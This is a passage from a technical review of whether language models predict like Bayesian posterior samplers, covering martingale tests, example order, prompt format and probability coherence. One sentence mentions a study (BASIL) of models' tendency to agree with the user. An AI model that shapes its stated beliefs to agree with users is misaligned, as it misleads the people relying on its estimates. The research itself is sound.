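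The ablation shows that positional encodings can cause order effects, but that these effects can be tiny. For GPT-4o mini, the standard deviation after 20 flips was 0.10, about fifty times as large as in the most order-sensitive of the small networks. After 200 flips it was still 0.05. A network can evidently learn to ignore its positional encodings almost entirely if doing so improves its predictions on the training data. Ordinary language models also have another source of order effects, because they process each token without access to later ones.

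Removing positional information does not guarantee that a predictor is Bayesian either. Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, 0.6 after one head and 0.3 after one tail. Its predictions depend only on the counts of heads and tails, yet it gives heads then tails a probability of 0.20 and tails then heads 0.15. Its average probability of heads on the second flip is 0.45 instead of 0.5, so it fails the martingale test.

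The small network without encodings had a mild version of this problem. Chlon and colleagues compared its loss over 200 flips with that of a Bayesian predictor. The network's loss was higher by about 0.002 bits per flip on average over orderings, and by 0.008 bits per flip on the worst orderings. An exact Bayesian predictor would have the same total loss in every order.

### Averaging over orderings

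Chlon and colleagues prove an identity that separates the cost of order from the rest of a model's error. Take the KL divergence of each prediction from the Bayesian one. Then

average divergence over single orderings = divergence of the averaged prediction + J

where J is never negative, and is zero if the prediction is the same in every order. For example, suppose the Bayesian prediction is 0.5, and the model gives 0.6 for one ordering of the data and 0.4 for the other. The averaged prediction is perfect. Each single prediction costs 0.020 nats, and all of that cost is J.

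A related inequality in the paper uses the spread across orderings to set a lower bound on the average excess loss. For GPT-4o mini after 20 flips, the bound is about 0.01 nats, whatever order-invariant predictor serves as the reference. That is about four times the excess loss from predicting the raw frequency of 7/10 instead of 2/3 after seven heads in ten flips.

In permutation averaging, a program runs the model on several random orderings of the same data and averages the probabilities. Chlon and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial classification tasks with eight examples each. Across orderings, the probability of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.13 on one kind of task and 0.19 on the other. Averaging over k orderings reduced the standard deviation almost exactly in proportion to 1/√k. This happens with averages of independent draws from any source, so the result confirms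 that the method works but provides no information about transformers.

They also shuffled the passages of evidence given to two models for 3,059 yes-or-no questions. Averaging each model's predicted probabilities across the orderings lowered the log loss by 0.104 nats for Qwen2 7B and by 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging could not have raised the loss, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the useful finding is the tenfold difference between two models of similar size.

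The averaged predictor is a different system from the model. Someone who gives the model one list of flips gets the output for that ordering, including its error. Good average behaviour would therefore support the posterior-sampler idealization for software that averages over many runs, but not for a single run. Averaging also does not remove errors that all orderings share. The failures in the 2024 coin tests were at least partly due to such errors, because Falck and colleagues had already shuffled the observed flips before each path, and the long paths still drifted. They kept the generated flips in the order the model produced them, so a full average over orderings would go further than their shuffling did.

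The theory offered for good average behaviour is weak. Chlon and colleagues bound a transformer's expected excess loss over n flips, compared with knowing the coin's bias, by a term of order √(n log n). A Bayesian's excess loss grows only as ½ log n. At 1,000 flips the two expressions are 83 and 3.5 nats. If the unspecified constant in the bound is one, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 would satisfy the bound on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with an excess loss of 82 nats. The proof also assumes much of what it needed to show, that the network tracks the running frequency of heads with an error that shrinks as 1/√t after t flips.

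The measurements are better than the theorem. Over 200 flips, the small trained networks lost only 0.3 to 0.4 bits more than a Bayesian reference on average. Another version of the paper reports that, after 256 examples of coin flips, the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.020 bits more per flip than the Bayesian prediction, and the 14B version lost 0.011 more. With four possible symbols instead of two, the excess losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Chlon and colleagues mixed in a 1% uniform guess before scoring to prevent very large losses.

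These losses are small in absolute terms but large for the amount of data the models had. After 256 flips, an ideal predictor loses only about 0.003 bits on the next flip by not knowing the exact bias. The 7B model predicted about as well as an ideal predictor would after roughly 30 flips, and the 14B model about as well as one would after 50.

When the numbers followed a linear relationship, the 7B model's excess loss for the next digit was 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 bits after 100.

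Chlon and colleagues also report that the Qwen models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies, especially with few examples. A raw frequency assigns zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Their other "non-Bayesian" baseline adds one to each count, but for a coin this is exactly the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior.

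### Are written coin flips exchangeable?

Another possible objection to the martingale tests is that a language model learns about coin flips from written lists, some invented by people and others simulated by programs. Suppose one person tends to alternate, writing heads with probability 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails. If a predictor considers this person and a fair coin equally likely sources, then, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the product of neighbouring flips in the sequences it generates averages about 0.20, and the product of flips two places apart averages about 0.27. Because these averages differ, the predictor fails the lagged-product test even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

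In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the sources are hidden Markov models, whose data are not always exchangeable. An exact posterior sampler under that theory therefore need not pass a martingale test, a related point that Falck and colleagues acknowledge.

A violation therefore refutes the hypothesis that the model treats the data as independent draws from one fixed but unknown source. It does not refute the broader claim that the model samples from a posterior over some wider set of sources, which is true of any model if the sources can be anything. But the broader claim no longer implies that a model with a uniform prior should predict heads with probability 2/3 after seven heads in ten flips, and it explains the violations only if someone can say which sources would produce them.

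Several details make it doubtful that written lists explain everything in the 2024 results:

- The prompts stated outright that the tosses were independent and identically distributed.
- Replacing ones and zeros with random words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" made no important difference, though hardly anyone records coin flips that way.
- The upward drift over 1,000 generated flips would require written lists in which ones become steadily more common.
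- Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the small GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences from simulated coins, which are exchangeable. It did better afterwards but still failed some of the checks.

None of this rules out the objection. Measurements of real written lists of flips would help, since an ideal predictor of text would reproduce their quirks.

### Repeated answers to one question

Kim and colleagues moved the test from coin flips, which people rarely use language models to continue, to multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B and two OLMo models to write a long list of answers to a single question, choosing each answer at random according to how likely it was to be correct. Each option was a single letter, so they could read the model's exact probabilities at each step instead of estimating them from samples.

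On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama's average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off. The early shift violates the martingale property. Kim and colleagues suggest that the answers already on the list summarize the model's uncertainty, and that this summary becomes informative only after several answers.

Stable averages do not prove that the later answers satisfy the martingale property, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose options A and B start out equally likely. If the first answer is A, the model gives A a probability of 0.9 for the second answer and 0.6 for the third, whatever the second answer was. If the first answer is B, it does the same for B. Averaged over all lists, A has a probability of 0.5 at every step. But on any list that begins with A, A's probability always falls from 0.9 to 0.6, which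 a martingale does not allow.

Kim and colleagues therefore also measured drift given a particular history, by comparing the prediction for the next answer with the average prediction several answers later. This is a better test, but they applied it only to histories among the five most likely at each of five lengths.

The prompt complicates both measurements because it required each answer to be independent of earlier ones. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the same probabilities at every step and pass the martingale test, whatever those probabilities were. Some of the early drift may therefore have occurred because the model didn't follow the instruction.

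Kim and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the drift. One was to ask the question several times in the ordinary way and put the resulting "seed answers" at the start of the list. Five seeds removed most of the early shift. The other was to fine-tune the model with a self-consistency loss. For each question, the model generates several lists, and a program averages its predictions at an earlier and a later position among the first six. The loss is

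−Σ over options of P_later(option) × log P_earlier(option)

Training treats the later average as fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the earlier average closer to it. This greatly reduced the measured drift, and combining it with seeds reduced it further.

Kim and colleagues measured how these changes affected Llama's answers on CommonsenseQA. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

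| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers, no seeds | 50.0 | 0.127 | 1.52 |
| List, one seed | 74.0 | 0.152 | 0.91 |
| List, five seeds | 78.0 | 0.197 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78.0 | 0.114 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0 | 0.067 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary question | 78.0 | 0.107 | 3.04 |

The paper interprets the stable distribution as the model's true belief, reached only after a settling period. The accuracy figures make this hard to accept for lists without seeds. Llama chose the right answer to 78% of the questions when asked normally, but the most frequent answer on its lists was right only 50% of the time. Similarly, OLMo 3.1 32B's accuracy was 56% without seeds and 75% with five. The distribution that the lists settle on seems to depend heavily on the task of writing a list. Seeds restore the accuracy, but they are answers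 to the ordinary question, so a model could achieve this just by copying them.

Less drift did not always come with better calibration. For Llama's lists on CommonsenseQA, adding seeds reduced the drift but increased the calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. On TinyMMLU, a small set of exam questions, the calibration error of OLMo 3 7B rose from 0.094 without seeds or fine-tuning to 0.140 after fine-tuning with one seed. The self-consistency loss rewards agreement between earlier and later predictions without comparing either to the correct answer.

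## Changing the order of examples and the format of the prompt

Martingale tests follow a model's predictions while it generates text. A simpler kind of test presents the same information in two prompts, for example with the worked examples reordered or extra spaces added, and compares the model's answers. The correct answer is the same both times, so an ideal predictor should respond to the change only if the presentation is itself evidence.

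Most researchers report changes in accuracy, which can poorly reflect how much the predicted probabilities change. If one order of examples gives "positive" a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.45, the model's top answer changes, although the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the top answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.46 nats.

### Early results on order

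In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label others. They tried all 24 orders of the four examples. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

The model was biased towards labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. These biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in one direction, so the probabilities still separated positive reviews from negative ones. With one prompt, moving the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

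Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by asking the model to label the string "N/A", which contains no opinion. With one prompt, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by its value for "N/A" and rescales the results to sum to one. For that prompt, the correction would lower a review's probability of being positive from 60% to 48%. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

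*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) reported similar swings. Li, Wang and colleagues note in *Order Matters* (2025) that some orders came close to the best results of the time, while others did little better than chance.

An ideal text predictor could lean slightly towards the last label, because some people group their examples by label. Suppose one prompt writer in ten lists all the examples with one label before those with the other, and the rest use a random order. Two positives followed by two negatives is one of two grouped orders but one of six random orders, so seeing it raises the probability that the writer groups examples from 10% to 25%. A writer who groups examples would make the next one negative, so before reading the next review, the predictor gives "negative" a probability of 62.5%. If the wording of the review is 20 times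 as likely in a positive review as in a negative one, the predictor then gives "positive" 92%, compared with 95% if it had ignored the order. This effect is far too small to explain the results on GPT-3.

### Order compared with the choice of examples

Li and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano and 14 newer open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The tasks included sorting news articles by topic, answering exam questions and solving mathematics problems. For each task, the researchers took ten sets of 8 to 28 examples and put each set in ten orders. They compared how much accuracy varied across orders of the same set with how much it varied across sets in a fixed order.

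The average standard deviation was 2.0 percentage points across orders of the examples and 2.3 across sets of examples. An ideal predictor shown independent examples would have a standard deviation of zero across orders, but its performance could still vary across sets because different examples carry different information.

Changing the examples also changes the text in the same arbitrary ways as reordering them. If the effects of these arbitrary changes and of the information in the examples add independently, the information accounts for a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. This rough calculation, based on averages over many models, suggests that much of the apparent benefit of choosing good examples comes from the same instability that makes order matter.

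Some models were much more sensitive than the average. Llama 3.1 8B sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories with 33% accuracy on average and 64% in the best of 128 orders. Larger open models tended to be more stable, but GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than 11 of the 14 open models. Changes in accuracy can also understate the effect of order, because a new order that fixes ten answers and spoils ten others leaves accuracy the same.

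These results are hard to explain by useful information in the order, because good orders did not carry over from one setting to another. Li and colleagues found that the best order for one set of mathematics problems did about as well as a random order on another set. *OptiSeq* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025) used only three examples and found that accuracy varied across the six possible orders by about 12 points on one kind of task and 17 on another. The best order differed between models and between individual test questions.

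Order effects can also be small. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, a 2026 paper on text classification and linear regression, the standard deviation of the loss across orders was about 11% of its mean.

### Training against the worst order

In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four other tasks. For each test question, they tried every order of the examples and recorded the average and the worst score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a reference answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average rose from 57.3 with two examples to 59.7 with four, but the worst score fell from 49.4 to 30.6.

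Part of this fall arises because four examples have 24 possible orders, while two have only two. The lowest of 24 scores will usually be lower than the lowest of two, even if the model is no more sensitive to order. The gap between 59.7 and 30.6 is still large for a change that an ideal predictor would ignore.

In the PEARL method, a second network reads each training prompt and proposes an order of its examples that raises the language model's loss. The language model then trains on that order, and training alternates between the two networks. With four examples, PEARL raised the worst-case score from 30.6 to 39.6 and the average from 59.7 to 63.1. Shuffling the examples at random during fine-tuning raised the worst case only to 31.8 and lowered the average. One explanation, from *Towards Order Fairness* (2026), is that training on shuffled prompts treats each order as a separate case and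 never directly penalizes the model for giving different predictions for two orders of the same examples.

The order of the examples could legitimately matter somewhat in the language tasks, but not in a second experiment by Chen and colleagues. They trained a small transformer from scratch to predict the values of a linear function from a few example points. A program generates the points independently, so the exact Bayesian prediction is the same in every order. With five examples, the normalized squared error of the ordinary network was 1.28 on average and 5.03 in the worst order. PEARL reduced these to 0.87 and 1.33.

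The ordinary network had probably learned this task poorly. If the inputs and the function's weights are standard Gaussian, as is usual for this task, a network that always answered zero would score about 1. Chlon and colleagues' small coin-flip networks barely responded to order even with positional encodings, so the large effects in this experiment are more likely to come from training than from a limit of the architecture.

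### Later examples count for more

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested whether models give equal weight to all the examples in a prompt. They gave Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models long lists of labelled examples and changed the relationship between inputs and labels partway through. The models relied more on examples closer to the question. If they had weighed all the examples equally, it would not have mattered which relationship came first.

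This result shows that the models do not treat the examples as exchangeable, but a Bayesian predictor could behave the same way if it allowed for the labeling rule to change partway through the list. Suppose ten examples follow the usual labels and the next ten follow reversed labels, and that each label fits its rule with probability 0.9. The whole list is then equally likely under the usual rule and the reversed rule, but about 3.5 billion times as likely under a switch from one to the other after the tenth example. Even if the switch had a prior probability of one in a million, an ideal predictor would be almost certain of it after seeing the list and would follow the later examples.

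In the same paper, when the labels contradicted what a model had learned in pretraining, its performance levelled off as more examples arrived, and no prompt the researchers tried fully fixed this. This result is harder to reconcile with ideal prediction, because a Bayesian predictor that gave the new rule any prior probability would eventually follow it, although a very small prior could delay this beyond the length of the prompt.

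Adding examples to a prompt can make their order matter more or less, depending on the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested models with 14 billion parameters on five random orders of the same examples. As the number of examples grew, accuracy varied less across orders on ordinary tasks, but more on tasks whose examples contained step-by-step reasoning. Some worked solutions may build on earlier ones, which would make the order informative. If the problems were independent, an ideal predictor's accuracy would not vary more across orders as examples were added.

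### Format as evidence about the writer

Unlike the order of examples, the format of a text can reveal a lot about who wrote it. Suppose a question and its answer come from one of two equally likely writers. The careful writer answers correctly 95% of the time and formats text sloppily 10% of the time. The careless writer answers correctly 60% of the time and formats sloppily 70% of the time.

If the question is tidy, the posterior probability of the careful writer is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

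0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 ≈ 0.86

If the same question is sloppy, the probability of the careful writer is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125, and the probability of a correct answer is

0.125 × 0.95 + 0.875 × 0.60 ≈ 0.64

Missing capitals and stray spaces lower the ideal predictor's accuracy by 22 points, but using the format still improves its predictions on average. A predictor that ignored the format would give a probability of 0.775 in both cases, and its average log loss would be 0.032 nats higher.

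Suppose the prompt instead contains two earlier answers by the same writer, one right and one wrong, with no formatting clues. The careful writer produces this pair with probability 0.95 × 0.05, and the careless writer with probability 0.60 × 0.40. The posterior probability that the writer is careful is 0.17, and the next answer is correct with probability 0.66. Swapping the two answers only swaps the factors in each product, so the prediction does not change.

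Language models can use writing style as evidence. Kossen and colleagues showed models private messages written by two of the researchers, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. The models learned from these examples to tell which of the two had written a new message.

Reordering independent examples should count as a departure if it changes the prediction by more than the small amount that could be justified because some lists are grouped. A change of format should count only if the prediction shifts more than the evidence about the writer warrants, or in the wrong direction. In a chat, for example, the person asking is usually not the one answering, so typos in the question should be weaker evidence of the reply's quality.

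Nobody can calculate how much a change of format should change a model's predictions for web text, but comparing models provides an indirect check. If models trained on similar text were responding to real evidence in it, they should roughly agree about which formats go with good answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 finding by Voronov and colleagues that no format was consistently best across models. This counts against the idea that the models were responding to real evidence, though differences in training data and later fine-tuning could also make them disagree.

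### Spacing, separators and scoring

According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) developed FormatSpread, a method that changes only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and reports the resulting spread in performance. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points on some models. Spacing is unlikely to predict answers that strongly in any population of writers.

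Some of the sensitivity in such studies comes from the scoring. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options and picks the highest. But the model may give most of its probability to starting with "The answer is" instead of a letter. If all the letters together have a probability of 2%, the method bases its choice only on that 2%. Like errors in rare contexts, errors about such unlikely continuations barely raise the training loss.

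Hua and colleagues compared this kind of scoring with a method in which a second language model reads each full answer and judges whether it matches the correct one. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small across 12 templates, though a range of 1.7 points would fit.

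*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports the scoring explanation with 140,000 answers from four models. Much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether a program could extract an answer from the model's output.

Accuracy can stay stable across templates while individual answers change. Using human annotators, Hua and colleagues found that only 73% of questions received the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge but 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the changes, although small shifts in probability could have caused some of them. Changes on individual questions matter for the posterior-sampler idealization even if they cancel out in the average.

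### Newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They paraphrased the questions and added typos, irrelevant characters and extra context such as personas. Reviewers judged that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

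| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Irrelevant characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The drops for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, are much smaller than those in the early studies. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates its robustness. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step only reduced its average drop under three harmful changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

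Typos are the most damaging change for both commercial models, but they also give the most information about the writer, so an ideal text predictor would have the most reason to change its predictions in response to them. Irrelevant quotation marks and line breaks give less information, so the 21.6-point drop they cause in Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence of a departure from ideal prediction.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in whether answers were correct between the question and its presentation. Presentation accounted for more than 25% in the commercial models and roughly half in most of the open ones. These are shares of the variance, not of the answers that changed. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, always fails on ten, and gets the other ten right in half of the formats. Presentation then accounts for about 20% of the variance, although only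 ten questions are unstable. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some of the variance attributed to presentation may be random variation in the output.

Larger failures still occur on particular tasks. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in a legal classification task when the prompt contained worked examples, but to 45.5% with a simpler prompt that had none, so at least 53% of the answers changed. About half of the correct answers were "yes". The two prompts contained different information, but relevant examples should improve an ideal predictor's answers on average, and here they made the model answer "yes" to nearly everything.

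### Variation between and within paraphrases

How a question is phrased usually reveals little about the writer. The same person could easily ask "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as prime minister?" or "Who became prime minister after Arthur Balfour?", so an ideal predictor should give nearly the same distribution of answers to both.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' answers depend on the wording of a question. They sampled 12 answers to each question, divided equally among several paraphrases, and represented each answer as a vector so that similar answers lay close together. The total variance of the vectors is the average variance within paraphrases plus the variance between the paraphrases' mean vectors. The second term's share of the total measures sensitivity to wording.

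This share is above zero even for a model that ignores wording, because the mean answer to each paraphrase varies by chance. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, the variance of that mean is a sixth of the variance of a single answer, so Cox and colleagues set the baseline at 16.7%. They used factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions to compare the base version of Llama 2 7B, trained only to predict text, with the chat version, which was trained further on human preferences.

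| Paraphrases × answers to each | Baseline (%) | TriviaQA, base (%) | TriviaQA, chat (%) | Natural Questions, base (%) | Natural Questions, chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3 | 44.2 | 46.3 | 40.3 | 43.9 |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 54.6 |

In every row, both models are above the baseline and the chat model is above the base model. Cox and colleagues conclude that further training made the model more sensitive to wording.

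Their formula makes this conclusion less certain. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small constant to the between-paraphrase variance and twice that constant to the total, so a question with no variation gets a 50% share. If the reported figures are averages over questions, a model whose answers to many questions never vary will seem more sensitive to wording in the first three rows. In the last row, where the baseline is also 50%, the difference between the chat and base models shrinks to about one point.

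A second comparison does not depend on this formula. Cox and colleagues tested how well the spread of a model's answers separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the chat model on TriviaQA, the score rose from 79.2 with 12 answers to one wording to 83.6 with two answers to each of six wordings. The base model's score rose only from 87.5 to 88.1. Repeating one wording therefore missed some of the chat model's uncertainty. Averaging over wordings gives a better estimate of it, much as permutation averaging does for order.

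## Checking stated probabilities against Bayes' rule

A tester can reorder or reword a prompt to see whether a model's answers change when they should stay the same. The tester can also collect several related probabilities from the model and check whether they are consistent with each other or match an independently calculated posterior.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having flu. The probability axioms then require it to give a 70% chance of not having flu. If the model also says that 80% of flu patients have a fever and 20% of other patients do, Bayes' rule determines its probability of flu for a patient with a fever:

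0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

An answer of 63% would agree with the model's own prior and likelihoods but could still be wrong. If only 10% of the patients at this clinic have flu, the correct posterior is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. Comparing the answer with an exact posterior can reveal a bad prior, which checks against the axioms or the model's own numbers cannot detect.

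### Token scores and stated numbers

Testers commonly get a probability from a model in one of two ways. They can read the scores the model gives to particular tokens, such as "heads" and "tails" after "The coin landed on", or they can ask the model for a number and use its reply, such as "63%", as the probability.

A model's token scores for a single text cannot violate Bayes' rule, but the probabilities it states can. *BASIL* (2025) studies how a model's tendency to agree with the user affects its updates. It calls stated probabilities "beliefs" without assuming that they correspond to anything inside the model.

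Token scores can mislead in a different way, because the probability that a model answers "heads" need not equal its estimate of how likely heads is. *BayesBench* (2026) treats the two as the same. Its coin test shows a model 100 flips, one per chat turn, repeatedly asks it to predict the next one, and compares its predictions with those from Laplace's rule. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the differently biased coins more clearly. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went close to 0% or 100% when Laplace's rule gave a probability far from either.

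A large model could show this extreme confidence even with a good estimate of the coin's bias. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always answering "heads" gives the most correct predictions on average. But a model that gives "heads" nearly all the probability is not sampling from the posterior predictive distribution, which would produce "heads" only about 75% of the time.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Suppose events A and B cannot both happen, and an agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. If the agent treats these as fair prices, it will pay 0.60 for a contract that returns 1 if A happens and 0.50 for a similar contract on B. It pays 1.10 in total and gets back at most 1, so it loses at least 0.10. An agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when its probabilities violate the axioms of probability.

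Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. In separate conversations, Qwen gave a 60% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 50% chance that someone else would, the same numbers as in the example.

The researchers tested three requirements, using ten scenarios for each: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one, two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, and a broader event must be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes. Gemini broke the third requirement when it gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas by a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

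When the models gave each probability in a separate conversation, they violated the requirements in more than 50% of scenarios for almost every combination of model and requirement. When they gave all the probabilities in one conversation, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but don't keep the same set of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

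The high rates across conversations are partly due to how strict the test is. Any deviation counts, however small, and the models' answers included some randomness, so asking the same question twice could produce a violation. Some pairs of questions also differ slightly in meaning. For example, a court can temporarily block a rule without striking it down, so a model should give "block" a somewhat higher probability. Other errors are too large for these explanations to be convincing. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not.

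The low rates within one conversation are not strong evidence of coherent beliefs, because the model's earlier answers are in its input. After stating 35% for an event, it can subtract to get 65% for the opposite. Having earlier answers in the input does not always keep probabilities stable, though. Kim and colleagues found that a model's probabilities drifted when it answered one question repeatedly.

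An ideal posterior sampler could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all forecasters think a Democrat has a 40% chance of winning, the other half think 60%, and each forecaster is coherent. The sampler draws a new forecaster for each conversation. If it answers the two election questions in separate conversations, it will draw forecasters with different views half the time, and the two probabilities will then sum to 80% or 120%. Within one conversation, the first answer reveals which kind of forecaster is speaking, so the second answer is consistent with it. Violations across conversations therefore do not refute the posterior-sampler idealization, though they still matter to someone who wants reliable forecasts.

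### The model's own priors and likelihoods

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested belief updates using token scores from base models. In one example, the options for a speaker's favourite author include William Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer reading social observers.

For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule says how far the log odds should move:

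expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The actual movement is

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

If the remark is three times as probable after "Jane Austen" as after "William Shakespeare", the expected update towards Austen is log 3, or 1.10. If Austen was half as probable as Shakespeare before the remark and is twice as probable after it, the observed update is log 4, or 1.39.

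The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed updates. Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and conversation history in ten categories. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of five families. It also gives the slope of the line fitted to the observed updates (1 for exact Bayesian updating) and the share of updates in the right direction.

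| Model family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Right direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4 → 67.9 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7 → 73.7 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4 → 74.3 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8 → 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3 → 75.8 |

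Larger models had higher BCCs. Across all the models tested, the correlation between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. The BCC also rose with scores on four of six common benchmarks. It trended upward during training, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Even the best of these models is far from following Bayes' rule exactly. A correlation does not depend on scale, so a model that always moved its log odds by a tenth of the right amount would have a perfect BCC of 1. The slopes show that the models moved too little. With a slope of 0.482, evidence that favours one option by ten to one multiplies its odds by only about three on average, assuming the fitted line passes through zero. From even odds, the model would reach a probability of 75%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 91%.

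The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spreads, so it combines two errors. For the larger Llama model, the observed updates had about 62% of the spread of the expected ones. Even with equal spreads, its slope would have been 0.739, the value of the correlation, because many of its updates were the wrong size or went in the wrong direction.

The BCC is compatible with the guarantee that token scores obey Bayes' rule, because it compares texts in two different orders. The likelihood comes from a text that names the author before the remark, and the posterior comes from a text that puts the remark first. The observed and expected updates agree exactly when the relative probabilities of the two authors are the same in both orders. The BCC is therefore close to a test of whether two sentences are exchangeable. Even an ideal text predictor could depart slightly from exchangeability,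 because people writing ordinary prose have reasons for putting one sentence before another.

Larger models may score better partly because they know more about which remarks fit which authors. A small model that knows little about Jane Austen will produce expected and observed updates that are mostly noise, which lowers their correlation. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Imran and colleagues suggest that the error-based measure used in that study may have penalized more confident models. Imran and colleagues tested only base models with up to about 15 billion parameters.

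Another check is whether a model's posteriors, averaged over the possible evidence, equal its prior. In the flu example, the model's numbers imply that 38% of patients have a fever. Its probability of flu should be 63% for those patients and about 10% for the rest, which gives a weighted average equal to the 30% prior. If the average were 36%, the model's numbers would imply that checking for a fever raises its probability of flu by 6 percentage points on average. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a test of this kind, based on the martingale property, on stated probabilities. It treats the result separately from whether a model acts on what it states, since an agent can act consistently on probabilities that violate the axioms.

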